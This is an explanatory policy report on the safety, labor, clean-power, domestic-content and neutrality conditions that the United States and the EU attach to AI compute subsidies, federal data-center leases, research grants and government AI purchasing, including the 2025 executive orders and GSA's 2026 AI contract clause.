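# Attaching Safety, Labor, Equity and Domestic-Content Conditions to AI Compute Subsidies and Government AI Purchasing

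## What it means to attach a condition to public money

Governments support artificial intelligence with grants for chip factories, computing time for researchers, public land for data centers, tax relief, and contracts for AI systems that their own agencies use. This support almost always comes with conditions, which are terms that a recipient must accept or that improve an applicant's chances of winning it. Some conditions only ensure that the public gets what it paid for. Others use the support to raise wages, cut emissions, bring manufacturing home, or reduce the harm an AI system might do. Such conditions long predate AI. For example, the Davis-Bacon Act of 1931 requires builders on much federally funded construction in the United States to pay the prevailing wage, which is the local going rate for each trade.

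A company that wanted federal land for an AI data center in early 2025 would have faced several such conditions at once. President Biden's order of January 14, 2025, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), required officials to ask applicants about labor standards and site security. The lease then had to require enough new clean power to match the data center's consumption hour by hour, protection for model weights (the numbers inside a trained model that determine its outputs), an agreement on government evaluation of the models, and a share of advanced chips from US factories. President Trump revoked the order in July 2025 (Federal Register, 2025), and the Energy Department later offered land at four of its own sites on different terms.

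The main goal of a program or purchase is the reason a legislature funds it or an agency makes it. A side condition is a requirement that serves some other goal. Lawyers also call these collateral, secondary or horizontal policies. Stacking means attaching several side conditions to the same grant, subsidy or contract. If the main goal of the land program was to get data centers for the most advanced AI built quickly in the United States, then the wage standards were a side condition, but it is less clear whether the model evaluations were one too.

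Safety and security requirements are easy to confuse because they sound alike. A security requirement protects a system, its weights or its data from theft or tampering. A safety requirement is meant to reduce harm from the system itself, through measures such as testing, incident reporting or maintaining limits on its behavior. The January 2025 order put the two in separate lease terms, though one of its sixteen selection factors combined them as "safety and security measures". A company can guard its weights perfectly and still release a model that helps its users write malware. Security supports safety, because a thief who copies the weights can remove the safeguards. But if a funding notice, which sets out who may apply for a US agency's money and on what terms, requires strong cybersecurity, it still contains no safety requirement unless it also covers what the model does.

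### Five forms of condition

A gate is a minimum that an applicant must meet before officials will consider it. It is easy to enforce, since the agency just sets aside any application that fails, but officials usually check a document only once. Under the 2022 CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidizes US chip factories, an applicant seeking more than $150 million had to submit a plan for employees' child care, as Pamilih describes in a Harvard Kennedy School series on industrial policy. Passing the gate required only a plan, so holding the company to it takes further measures.

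A scored criterion adds points to an application, and an applicant can make up for weakness on it with strength elsewhere. The chip program favored applicants that promised not to buy back their own shares for five years, but a company could decline and still win. Officials enforce the criterion when they rank applications, and a losing bidder on a US contract can protest that the agency misapplied its own criteria. After the award, a promise that earned points binds the winner only if officials write it into the agreement.

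With a price preference or bonus, the government sets a monetary value on meeting the condition. When US civilian agencies compare bids under the Buy American Act, they generally add 20 percent to the lowest foreign offer if the competing domestic bidder is a large business, and 30 percent if it is a small one. The surcharge is only for comparison, so if the foreign bid still wins, the agency pays the price actually bid. With a bonus, the government pays extra for compliance. In 2022 Congress set the investment tax credit for large clean-power projects at 6 percent of cost, or 30 percent if the builder pays prevailing wages and employs apprentices. Auditors enforce these conditions. A recipient that finds a condition too expensive can skip it and take less money. This approach suits goals that can be measured in dollars or percentages better than it suits safety testing, because there is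 no agreed price for a well-run test.

A contract clause binds the recipient after the award, and officials can enforce it by withholding payment, ending the contract or taking money back. Pamilih notes that a chip company can lose its entire award if it expands manufacturing in China or another "country of concern" within ten years. Some penalties go beyond the loss of the award. A Trump order of March 26, 2026 put a clause into federal contracts against "racially discriminatory DEI activities" (diversity, equity and inclusion). The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *Federal Contractors Face New Compliance Risks, Litigation Possibilities Under DEI Executive Order* (2026), lists termination, debarment (exclusion from future federal work) and liability under the False Claims Act as consequences of a breach. That act lets the government and private whistleblowers sue over false claims for payment.

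The usual remedy for breaking a grant condition is loss of the money. A heavier remedy requires clear notice in advance, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Funding Conditions* (2026). It also requires the consent of whoever would pay. In *Landor v. Louisiana* (2026), the Supreme Court refused to hold prison officers personally liable under terms that only their employer had accepted. By that reasoning, a grant condition on securing model weights binds the company that signs it, but the company's engineers owe no damages unless they also agreed to be liable.

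A reporting duty requires the recipient to disclose information such as who invested, how much power the site draws, and what went wrong. Legally it is usually a contract clause and carries the same penalties as other conditions. But a company can comply fully without changing anything else it does, so the effect depends on whether an official reads the reports and has some power to act on them. *Enact Enforceable Conditions on Data Center Development on Federal Land and Waters*, from the AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of the AI industry, proposes monthly reports to an agency that would enforce the rules.

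A government can pursue one goal through any of these forms. To promote testing for dangerous capabilities before a model's release, for example, it could turn away developers that have no testing program, award points for a better one, pay a bonus for an outside audit, write the tests into the agreement and stop payment if the developer skips them, or only ask to see the results. It could publicly call any of these a safety condition.

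### Who can impose one

In the United States, Congress has the firmest authority to attach conditions to public money, since it controls spending and can set terms by statute. In December 2022 it barred federal agencies from buying semiconductors traceable to certain named Chinese companies, with the ban taking effect five years later. On February 17, 2026, the FAR Council, which writes federal purchasing rules, proposed the regulation to implement the ban, according to the law firm Covington's *Inside Government Contracts* blog.

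Presidents can move faster. The Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949 lets them set federal procurement policy. *Improving Economy and Efficiency in Federal Contracting* (2022) counts 35 executive orders that relied on it between 1993 and March 2022, and finds that their use rose sharply and their scope widened. The March 2026 order on DEI included the text of the contract clause. The FAR Council told agencies to begin using it on April 17, about three weeks later, according to Miller & Chevalier's *FAR Council Advances Trump Administration's Anti-DEI Goals*.

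Agencies and the president's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) have less power than Congress to set conditions. OMB writes government-wide guidance, but in July 2026 a federal judge in Massachusetts held that the administration cannot use a change of policy to rewrite grants it has already awarded, as Law360 reported in *Judge Says OMB Can't Change Grant Terms After Award*. An agency can add a condition to a grant only where Congress has delegated the power, and whether it has may depend on a few words in a statute. When the Justice Department made recipients of police grants certify compliance with an immigration information-sharing law, it relied on a statutory phrase about "all other applicable Federal laws." The Congressional Research Service reports that three federal appeals courts found the phrase too narrow to authorize this and a fourth found it broad enough. An agency that wanted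 to add model testing to a computing grant would need to find words in its own statute that authorize the requirement.

The contracting officer, who signs for the government, must follow all of these rules but still chooses the evaluation factors and their weights for each purchase. The officer also has a large say in whether anyone enforces a clause.

### When a condition counts as unrelated

The law requires a link, which lawyers call a nexus, between a condition and the purpose of the spending. How close the link must be depends on the jurisdiction and on whether the government is giving money away or buying something.

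The leading case on conditions attached to federal grants is *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987). South Dakota let 19-year-olds buy beer of up to 3.2 percent alcohol, as the National Constitution Center recounts. In 1984 Congress directed the Transportation Secretary to withhold some highway money from states with a drinking age below 21, and South Dakota stood to lose 5 percent of certain grants. The Supreme Court upheld the condition as "directly related" to safe interstate travel, one of the main purposes of highway spending. Justice O'Connor argued in dissent, excerpted in the Bill of Rights Institute's *South Dakota v. Dole (1987)*, that the drinking age had "nothing to do" with highway funding and was simply a rule about who may drink. The justices disagreed largely about how broadly to describe the purpose of the money.

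The majority's broad description has made the test easy to meet. The Congressional Research Service calls it a "low bar". The Supreme Court has never struck down a condition as insufficiently related, and most of those that failed in lower courts came from agencies rather than Congress. The requirement appears to cover private recipients as well as states. The January 2025 land order set out five guiding principles, listing clean power and benefits for construction workers beside national security. If Congress wrote a similar list into a statute, most side conditions would become stated purposes, making the test even easier to meet.

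Courts scrutinize conditions on speech more closely. The Supreme Court struck down a rule requiring groups that received federal money for HIV/AIDS work abroad to adopt a policy opposing prostitution, because the rule also governed the positions they took outside the funded program. Any condition requiring an AI company to profess particular views would have to comply with that ruling.

Presidential procurement orders face a separate test. The purpose of the 1949 statute is an "economical and efficient system" of purchasing, and in *AFL-CIO v. Kahn* (1979) the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. looked for "a sufficiently close nexus" between that purpose and the president's program. The Government Contractor's *How Presidential Power Over Procurement Can Be a Vehicle for Social Change* (2022) quotes the passage. The court upheld President Carter's order denying large contracts to companies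 that broke his wage and price guidelines, on the theory that slower inflation would hold down the government's own costs.

Other courts have not accepted reasoning that loose, and Arnold & Porter describes the split. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit struck down a minimum wage for contractors, holding that a president may only carry out the statute's operative provisions, which mostly concern how the government itself buys. Three more appeals courts took similarly narrow views when they rejected a vaccine mandate for contractors, while the Tenth Circuit followed the Washington court's broader reading. The Supreme Court has never ruled on the question.

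The DEI order has reopened this question. In an April 2026 complaint, summarized in Greenberg Traurig's *FAR Council Issues Deviation Implementing EO 14398*, plaintiffs argue that forcing contractors to accept compliance as material under the False Claims Act lacks a sufficient nexus to economy and efficiency. On October 14, 2026, a federal judge in Baltimore declined to block the order while the case continues, and read it as covering only intentional discrimination that federal law already forbids (Wiessner 2026, *US judge won’t block Trump order targeting DEI by federal contractors*). Read that narrowly, the order mostly adds penalties to existing duties. An order requiring AI vendors to test their models would create a new duty, and its chances of surviving a challenge would depend a good deal on which appeals court heard the case.

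In the European Union, Article 67 of the 2014 directive on public procurement lets a public buyer use social and environmental award criteria if they are linked to the subject matter of the contract. The link can be to any stage of a product's life, including how it is made, so a buyer may give points for fair-trade coffee. In *EVN and Wienstrom* (2003), however, the EU's Court of Justice rejected an Austrian electricity tender that gave points for renewable power a supplier could deliver beyond what the buyer expected to use, because that surplus was not part of the purchase. The directive's preamble also excludes criteria about a company's general corporate policy. A ministry could therefore score the testing of the AI system it is buying, but would have trouble scoring the vendor's safety practices across all its models. The two are hard to separate when the vendor serves every customer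 with the same general-purpose model.

### Sorting six conditions

Suppose a government subsidizes a data center mainly to expand the country's capacity to train and run advanced AI. One way to sort the conditions on the subsidy is by how much less capacity the program would add without each one.

| Condition | Why it might serve the main goal | Why it might not | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight security | A rival that steals the weights gets the product of the subsidy for nothing | Developers already have reason to guard them | Close |
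| Model testing | A serious accident could shut the site or turn the public against it | Capacity grows whether or not anyone tests the models | Disputed |
| Clean power | The site needs new generation, and the local grid may have none to spare | The site needs electricity, and gas may arrive sooner | Disputed |
| Domestic chips | A blockade or export ban abroad could halt expansion | US plants may not make enough of the right chips | Disputed |
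| Prevailing wage | Better pay may attract skilled crews and prevent stoppages | Scarce electricians may already earn that much | Disputed, weaker |
| Child care | It may widen the pool of workers | A finished data center employs few people | Remote |

Readers would mostly agree on where to place the conditions at the two ends of the table, but they would differ on those in the middle, such as clean power. The January 2025 order required new clean generation in the lease itself. Perkins Coie's *Department of Energy Solicits Proposals for AI Data Centers and Co-located Power* reports that the Energy Department's later solicitations also require new power sources but prefer nuclear and geothermal. AI Now would ban nuclear power from these sites along with oil and gas. All three call for additional power, so that requirement looks close to the main goal, but they differ on which kinds to allow.

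The Department of Energy and AI Now also disagree about the goal. The department's *U.S. Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers* (2025) presents its Oak Ridge offer as part of an effort to promote American leadership in AI. AI Now wants publicly owned data centers that serve public research and do no military work, and it treats renewable power as one of the program's goals. None of its six proposed conditions covers the security of model weights.

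The importance of model testing also depends on the subsidy's purpose. An official who thinks the subsidy exists to add computing capacity will treat testing, like wage conditions, as a worthy extra that takes time. If the purpose is national security, testing belongs with weight security, because a government that pays for powerful models has to know what they can do. The January 2025 order took the national-security view and included a lease term on evaluations to assess "the national-security or other significant risks" of the models. The choice of purpose would hardly matter under *Dole*, since Congress could probably impose all six conditions, but it matters a great deal to an official who has to decide which ones to drop when the project falls behind schedule.

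## Conditions on public computing power, federal land and research money

In January 2025 the Biden administration wrote a long list of conditions for AI data centers on federal land. By that autumn the Trump administration had kept some, loosened others and dropped the rest. Other public support for AI computing, from free computing time for academics to state tax breaks, has its own conditions, few of which concern safety.

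### The January 2025 order

President Biden's order aimed to get data centers for the most advanced models running quickly on federal land. The Defense and Energy Departments each had until February 28, 2025 to find at least three suitable sites, if possible, and until June 30 to name winning developers. Leases would then set targets of starting construction by January 1, 2026 and reaching full capacity by the end of 2027. That timetable is the first of ten lease terms in the Federal Register text, and most of the other nine are side conditions.

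To apply for a lease, a developer had to submit plans for financing, construction, the AI training it expected to do, labor standards and laboratory security. Officials would then judge the application against sixteen criteria, to which the order assigned no weights. The labor criterion covered prevailing wages, registered apprentices and a project labor agreement, a collective agreement that fixes pay and working conditions before hiring starts. It also included a plan to address the risks that AI poses to workers. None of the ten lease terms mentioned wages, so a promise to pay prevailing wages would have bound the developer only if officials chose to write it into the lease.

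The lease terms were firmer on money and power. Developers had to pay for everything, including the government's environmental reviews, new transmission lines, eventual demolition and rent at market value. In effect the government contributed land and quicker permits, which limited its leverage, since a company with a good private site could build there instead. The requirement to match electricity use with new clean power every hour was strict. A solar farm that generated enough electricity over a year would still fail it every night unless the developer added storage or another source. The definition of clean power was fairly broad, however, and included nuclear plants, as well as gas plants that captured at least 90 percent of their carbon dioxide.

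The domestic content rule allowed more discretion. Developers had to buy an "appropriate share" of their most advanced chips, measured by value, from US factories "to the maximum extent practicable", or write a plan to qualify American-made chips for their data centers as soon as practicable. Officials would have decided what share was appropriate and whether a plan was good enough. To promote competition, developers also had to plan to offer spare computing power to startups on nondiscriminatory terms, and officials were to pick at least one consortium of small or medium-sized organizations if a qualified one applied.

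The lease's security term required developers to follow federal technical standards for cyber, supply-chain and physical protection, including protection of model weights. The safety term required anyone owning or operating one of these data centers to sign a memorandum of understanding with the AI Safety Institute, the government's AI testing body, which the Trump administration later renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The memorandum would "facilitate collaborative research and evaluations" on any model that a company developed, ran or stored at the site.

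That coverage is wide, but the duty was limited. The order set no standard for a model to pass and no consequence for a bad result, and it did not delay a model's release until testing was finished. Another term required companies to cooperate in recurring assessments of their models' national security implications, but it did not say what should happen if one raised concerns. The government would have learned a good deal about the models, but it would have needed some other legal power to stop one.

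The two departments could also omit or limit almost any lease condition that they judged inconsistent with national defense, national security or the public interest. A secretary who thought that hourly matching or model evaluation would slow a project too much could have dropped that requirement without any change to the order.

### What the July 2025 order kept and dropped

The departments never got far enough to use that discretion. In spring 2025 the Department of Energy was still asking companies for information, and it expected to grant land by long-term lease or easement. On July 23 President Trump revoked the whole January order with one sentence in a new order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). The department released its solicitation for land at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, on September 30. The table compares the two orders with that solicitation to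 show what officials asked for once the January terms were gone.

| Condition | January 2025 order | July 2025 order | Oak Ridge solicitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Developer pays all costs and market rent | Federal loans, grants and tax incentives possible | Developer pays, but may apply for a federal loan |
| Power | New clean supply, matched hourly | No requirement | New generation or a plan for it; grid power allowed at first |
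| Wages | Selection criterion | None | Prevailing wage "may apply" |
| US-made chips | Lease term: a share, or a plan | None | Domestic supply is an optional factor |
| Security | Lease term that names model weights | General reference to national security | Security plan, with reviews during the lease |
| Foreign ties | Investors disclosed; officials may limit them | None specific | Gate: majority US ownership and control |
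| Model evaluation | Lease term | None | None in the selection factors or general lease requirements |

The July order expanded the subsidy and cut its conditions. It told the Commerce Department to offer financial support to data centers and their suppliers, which could include loans, grants, tax incentives and agreements to buy their output. A project qualifies if, for example, its sponsor commits $500 million or it adds more than 100 megawatts of demand. The order also presumes that federal aid below half of a project's cost does not amount to substantial federal control, so aid of that size would not trigger the environmental review that federal law requires for major government actions.

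The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) justified the revocation on the grounds that the old order would have burdened developers with "pages of DEI and climate requirements". The climate objection is fair, since the January text refers to clean power throughout. But none of its sixteen criteria or ten lease terms mentions diversity, equity or inclusion by name. The nearest provision steered officials toward sites where cancer risk from air pollution was no higher than the national average. Neither objection applies to the terms on model evaluation and weight security, which the revocation also removed.

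Officials restored some of the conditions by other means. The Department of Energy's *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025), the Oak Ridge solicitation, is stricter than the January order on foreign ties. An applicant must be organized under US law with majority domestic ownership and control, and the department will not review offers from foreign companies. A winner must report any change in its foreign connections within fifteen business days, and it cannot appeal the department's findings.

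The substance of the cost rule also remains. A project must be viable without any federal contribution, and the developer must take the land as it is, pay for utilities and later restore the site. But the developer may apply for an Energy Department loan of up to 80 percent of eligible costs for as long as thirty years. A federal rule against collecting two benefits for one project may restrict such a loan if the developer also rents the land below the market rate.

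The solicitation turned much of the rest into topics for applicants to describe in their project plans, which must cover seventeen topics, including security, water use, community outreach and the local workforce. The department ranks the project plan among the two least important of its five selection factors. The rent offered to the government and the applicant's finances matter most, and together they outweigh everything else. A well-funded applicant could therefore win with a mediocre security plan, although the department can demand improvements later and can end the lease over a serious risk. The solicitation's safety provisions concern physical safety, such as a builder's accident record. None of the selection factors covers testing of the AI models that run in the building.

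### The sites in late 2026

Paducah, a former uranium enrichment plant in Kentucky, is the furthest along of the sites with published figures. The Department of Energy's November 2025 request sought leases "solely funded by the applicants", according to Nuclear News' *DOE seeks proposals for AI data centers at Paducah* (2025). In July 2026 the department picked the investment company Brookfield to develop and operate the campus and the utility NextEra to supply its power. The department's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) puts the private investment at more than $100 billion for 1.8 gigawatts of computing. The department expects about 8,000 construction jobs and 600 permanent ones, or more than $160 million of investment per permanent job.

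The power supply would probably have failed the January order's clean power test, because NextEra plans two gigawatts of new gas-fired generation with up to 2.6 gigawatts of battery storage and the announcement mentions no carbon capture. The clean power condition has been replaced by one meant to limit electricity bills. Under the president's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, the project is to have more generating and storage capacity than the campus needs, so that it can send the excess to the regional grid and help hold down bills. Both administrations wanted much the same protection for other customers, since the January order had also asked applicants how they would keep data centers from raising those customers' electricity costs.

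The department expects construction at Paducah to finish in 2031, four years after the January order's target for full operation. Removing the side conditions was therefore not enough to make building on federal land fast. The date does not rule out that the conditions would have added delay, because nobody tested the 2027 target and Paducah is a very large project that includes its own power plants. The power agreement still needs approval from Kentucky's utility regulator.

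The other sites are further behind or on hold. At Savannah River in South Carolina, the federal nuclear weapons agency chose the contractor Amentum in July 2026 to negotiate a phased lease that includes two gigawatts of on-site generation (World Nuclear News, *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project*, 2026). The department received proposals for Oak Ridge by its December 2025 deadline but turned them down for now. A department spokesman said in August 2026 that officials would concentrate on signing leases at Paducah and at Portsmouth, Ohio (Pounds, *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge -- for now*). The spokesman gave no other reason, and the department has not ruled out data centers at Oak Ridge later. The July order also directed the Interior Department to offer land but set no deadline or number of sites.

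Paducah also shows a practical problem with putting model evaluation in a land lease. Brookfield builds and finances infrastructure, and the announcement names no AI developer as a tenant. Under the January terms, the data center's owner or operator would have signed the evaluation agreement, even though someone else would train the models. Such a clause works only if the owner or operator passes the duty on to its tenants, and a tenant with access to several data centers could move its most sensitive work elsewhere. *Special Compute Zones*, a proposal to trade faster permits for security commitments, would face the same problem.

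### Computing time and research grants

The federal government also gives away computing power through the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which offers researchers and teachers at US institutions free computing time, data and access to models. The National Science Foundation (NSF) opened it as a pilot in January 2024 with ten other federal agencies and 25 outside partners, most of them companies. It is much smaller than the land program, but safety was prominent in it. NSF devoted the first research call to safe, secure and trustworthy AI, with topics such as testing systems, making models easier to interpret and defending them against attack. OpenAI, one of the partners, offered up to $1 million in credits for research on safety, evaluations and social effects.

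Reserving computing time for safety research supports projects that study how AI systems fail, but it places no safety requirements on the other projects using the same machines. For academic work, this may be a better use of public resources than a safety requirement, since few university teams train models powerful enough to justify a full set of tests. Making safety the main goal of an allocation also avoids having to rank it against wages or clean power. However, the next call for proposals can have a different theme. California may one day face the same choice with CalCompute, its planned public computing cluster.

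The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 endorsed NAIRR, and the following month NSF began looking for an organization to run it permanently. NSF has changed its ordinary research grants more sharply. In April 2025 it announced that its awards should create opportunities for all Americans and not favor some groups over others, and that it would no longer support research on misinformation that could be used to restrict protected speech. It then canceled more than a thousand existing awards. Some AI research comes close to what these policies rule out, including work on bias in automated decisions and on detecting machine-made propaganda.

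An August 2025 executive order went further. It told agencies to have political appointees review new awards, to fund work that demonstrably advances the president's priorities, and to write grants so that the government can end them for convenience. The July 2026 ruling limits how far officials can add such terms to existing grants, but new grants can include them. A team doing multi-year safety research can therefore do everything it promised and still lose its funding when priorities change.

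Since October 2025, NSF has also required the senior researchers on a proposal to certify that they have recently completed training in research security, which covers risks such as undisclosed foreign ties. This precondition for funding is easy to check, but it concerns security rather than safety.

### State tax exemptions

States subsidize computing on a larger scale than NAIRR does, mostly by waiving sales tax on servers and other data center equipment. Owners replace servers every few years, so the benefit recurs. Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centers, gave up $928 million this way in fiscal year 2023, according to the legislature's auditors.

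Virginia's conditions reflect its main goal, which is to attract investment. When the auditors reported in 2024, a company had to invest at least $150 million and create 50 jobs that paid at least one and a half times the local average wage to qualify for the exemption. In distressed areas, $70 million and 10 jobs were enough. Companies could keep the exemption until 2040 if they invested $35 billion and created 1,000 jobs, and until 2050 if they invested $100 billion and created 2,500 jobs. The law set no condition on the source of a data center's electricity. Unlike a prevailing-wage requirement, the wage rule covers the permanent staff and leaves out the construction crews, who outnumber them many times over at a typical site.

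Illinois requires a larger investment but fewer jobs. Its 2019 law calls for $250 million over five years and 20 full-time jobs that pay at least 120 percent of the average county wage. Within two years of opening, the data center must also become carbon neutral or earn a recognized green building certificate. The energy condition is milder than it looks, because a certificate for an efficient building is much easier to get than clean power for every hour of operation.

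The minimum terms amount to $3 million of investment per job in Virginia and $12.5 million in Illinois, which suggests that data centers are a weak way to create permanent jobs. Neither law makes the exemption depend on testing models or protecting their weights. The state revenue and development offices that run these programs can check payrolls and invoices, but they have no staff who could judge a test for dangerous capabilities. A state that wanted to require such a test would probably have to accept a certificate from an outside auditor, much as Illinois does for green buildings.

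### Europe's gigafactories

The European Union's nearest equivalent is the AI gigafactory, a computing center with roughly 100,000 advanced AI chips. In 2025 the European Commission proposed €20 billion to help build up to five of them, with private investors supplying most of the capital. Its first call, for non-binding expressions of interest, drew 76 responses proposing 60 sites in 16 member states.

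The Commission wanted plans to cover power capacity and the efficient use of energy and water, but it did not require the hourly matching that President Biden's order would have imposed. European supply is a harder goal. The Commission presents the gigafactories as a way to depend less on foreign computing, yet the most capable AI chips are overwhelmingly designed by American companies, above all Nvidia, and made in Taiwan. A strict European-content rule for chips would leave the gigafactories without the chips they need. Europe can more realistically set conditions on who owns the site, who controls access to it and where the data stays.

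The program lists trustworthy AI among its purposes, but the binding safety duties come from a general law, the EU's AI Act. The Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them (including by trying to make them misbehave), report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft. It presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

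The January 2025 order had to make model evaluation a lease condition because no federal statute required it, so the requirement ended when the lease terms were removed. In Europe, the duty to test models would remain even if a government removed every side condition from the gigafactory program. That duty also applies to companies that take no public money, so a developer that trains a model in Kentucky and sells it in Europe must run the same tests as one that trains it in a European gigafactory.

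## Conditions on government purchases of AI

A land lease binds whoever runs the data center, but a purchase contract can govern the AI itself more directly because the seller either built the model or pays the company that did. Since 2024 the US government has issued four sets of rules on buying AI, and their emphasis has moved from risk to domestic supply and then to ideological neutrality. In 2026 officials tried to combine several of these goals in a single contract clause, which went through three public versions.

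### The rules of 2024 and 2025

OMB's memo M-24-18, from September 2024, set its strictest requirements for AI that could affect people's rights or safety. An agency buying such a system had to seek contract terms that gave it the vendor's documentation, let it test and monitor the system, and required prompt reports of serious incidents. These requirements had little time to work because OMB replaced the memo about six months later.

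The replacement, M-25-22 of April 2025, is mostly about competition and control over government data. It tells agencies to avoid depending on one vendor and to stop vendors from training commercial models on nonpublic government data without consent. It also sets a policy of maximizing the use of AI developed and produced in the United States. A companion memo, M-25-21, still requires testing but makes it the agency's job. The agency must test a "high-impact" system before using it and write an assessment of its effects, while the vendor mainly supplies information.

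President Trump's order of July 23, 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, sets two conditions for large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) quotes both conditions, which are known as the Unbiased AI Principles. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to be truthful when a user asks for facts or analysis, and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete. "Ideological neutrality" requires it to be a nonpartisan tool, and bars its developer from deliberately encoding partisan judgments in its answers unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. If an agency ends a contract because the vendor broke these terms and did not fix the problem in a reasonable time, the vendor pays to remove the system.

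OMB implemented the order in December 2025 with memo M-26-04. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes the memo's requirements as transparency, documentation and disclosure duties for vendors. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to revise their purchasing policies, according to Mondaq's *In Bid to Ban Woke AI, White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*.

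The order's truth-seeking requirement is close to an ordinary quality specification, since an agency that buys a model to answer questions needs accurate answers. The neutrality requirement looks more like a side condition, but it is harder to classify. Training a model to favor diversity programs doesn't make it worse at summarizing invoices, though the order's supporters could reply that a model slanted on one subject may be slanted on others that an agency cares about.

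### The March draft

The General Services Administration (GSA) buys on behalf of the whole government. Agencies order commercial products through its Multiple Award Schedule, a catalog of standing contracts, so one new clause there can reach thousands of vendors. On March 6, 2026, five days before OMB's deadline, GSA released a draft of clause 552.239-7001. Sheppard Mullin's *GSA's New Proposed "American AI" Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026) describes how GSA did this through a routine update of the catalog instead of formal rulemaking. GSA expected the update to take effect in late March or April.

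The draft text, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), began with data protection. The government would own everything its staff put into an AI system and everything it produced. Vendors could not use either to train models, and their employees could not read the material except where strictly necessary to provide the service or respond to an incident. Vendors had 72 hours to report an incident, under a statutory definition that covers cybersecurity. These conditions address security rather than safety, and the two can conflict, because a vendor whose staff may not read prompts will find it harder to notice misuse of the model. GSA kept limits on human access in its next draft, and a trade association of federal contractors asked it to clarify whether they ruled out human review for safety or abuse moderation (Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's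 *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026)).

The domestic content rule that came next was much stricter than OMB's policy. Contractors could use "only American AI Systems", and the ban on foreign AI covered any component that a non-US entity had made, developed or controlled. Since developers build on open-source software and published research from many countries, few vendors could have been confident that their commercial products complied.

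The license went furthest, giving the government an irrevocable right to use the system for the length of the contract "for any lawful Government purpose". The system "must not refuse" a request because of the vendor's discretionary policies, and the clause would have overridden any conflicting terms of service. Vendors would not, however, have had to retrain a model or alter its weights. A vendor would therefore have had to switch off a filter that blocked certain requests, but could have left in place a reluctance that the model learned in training. This distinction would have been hard to apply, because developers train models to refuse requests largely to carry out their own policies. A contracting officer would have had trouble telling whether a refusal came from a filter or from training.

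The last duties concerned neutrality. Contractors had to make "commercial efforts" to ensure that their systems followed the Unbiased AI Principles and did not favor "ideological dogmas such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion". GSA could run its own automated tests at any time for bias, truthfulness, safety and unsolicited ideological content, and could suspend a system that did badly. But contractors faced a special penalty, liability for the cost of removing the system, only if they breached the neutrality principles. A contractor whose model proved dangerous faced suspension and the ordinary remedies for breach.

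As a safety measure, the terms on managing changes required a contractor to notify the government within seven days of identifying a change to the service that materially increased bias or weakened "safety guardrails or behavioral constraints". The government would therefore have learned when a vendor relaxed its limits, and would also have held a license to override some of them.

### What the June draft and the final text changed

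After industry objected, GSA extended the comment period to April 3, postponed the clause to a later catalog update, and published a rewritten version in the Federal Register on June 17. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, compare the two drafts provision by provision. GSA replaced the license for any lawful purpose and the rule against refusals with a license limited to the work described in the contract. It also changed the ban on foreign AI to a duty to "maximize the use of" models under US control, which is close to what OMB's memo had asked for.

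GSA removed the reference to DEI, but it made the neutrality duty stricter by also removing the phrase "commercial efforts", so contractors had to "ensure" compliance. Vendors would now receive written notice and a chance to fix the problem before they owed removal costs. The July 2025 order had called for such a chance, but the March draft had left it out.

More than 75 comments arrived by the August deadline. Palantir, which sells data platforms to many agencies, asked GSA to withdraw the rule (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). BSA, a software industry group, said in its filing that the neutrality principles were infeasible to implement. The contractors' coalition explained that a company building a product on someone else's model can control its own instructions to the model, but any slant comes mostly from training data and weights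 that the company never sees.

GSA issued the final text of its AI contract clause at the end of September, and the clause took effect on October 19, 2026. GSA issued it as a class deviation, which lets an agency depart from its own regulations immediately and write the formal rule later. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) and *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, from the law firm Wiley, describe what changed.

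| Term | March draft | June draft | Final text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Any contract for AI capabilities | Contracts where an LLM processes government data | Purchases where an LLM is a material feature; contractors' internal tools excluded | Narrowed |
| Government data | Government owns inputs and outputs | Same, with contractors' own data protected | Protection remains; definition of outputs narrower | Kept |
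| License for "any lawful" use, no refusals under vendor policy | Yes | Removed; use limited to contract scope | No reported return | Dropped |
| Priority over conflicting vendor terms | Yes | Yes | Yes | Kept |
| Foreign AI | Banned, including components | "Maximize" US-controlled models | Rules on origin and control remain, with exceptions for open components | Softened |
| Neutrality | "Commercial efforts"; names DEI | Must "ensure"; DEI not named | "Reasonable efforts" at accuracy and objectivity; test documents on request | Tightened, then softened |
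| Vendor's share of removal costs | No cap | Cap set in each contract, after notice | Cap of 25 percent of the affected order | Softened |
| Government's own tests, including for safety | Yes | Yes | Yes | Kept |
| Power to suspend use | Until the vendor fixes the problem | Same | At any time | Strengthened |
| Seven-day notice when guardrails weaken | Yes | Yes | Yes | Kept |

Unlike most of the contested terms, the seven-day notice stayed almost unchanged through all three versions. It is a modest requirement, though. The contractor reports after it has identified the change, so the weaker model may already be in use. Under the June wording, the notice had to describe the change, its purpose, how the vendor evaluated it and any new risks. None of the versions set a minimum level for the guardrails or required the agency's approval. The agency's recourse after a notice is to suspend the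 system, and the final text made that easier by allowing suspension at any time, not only over performance problems.

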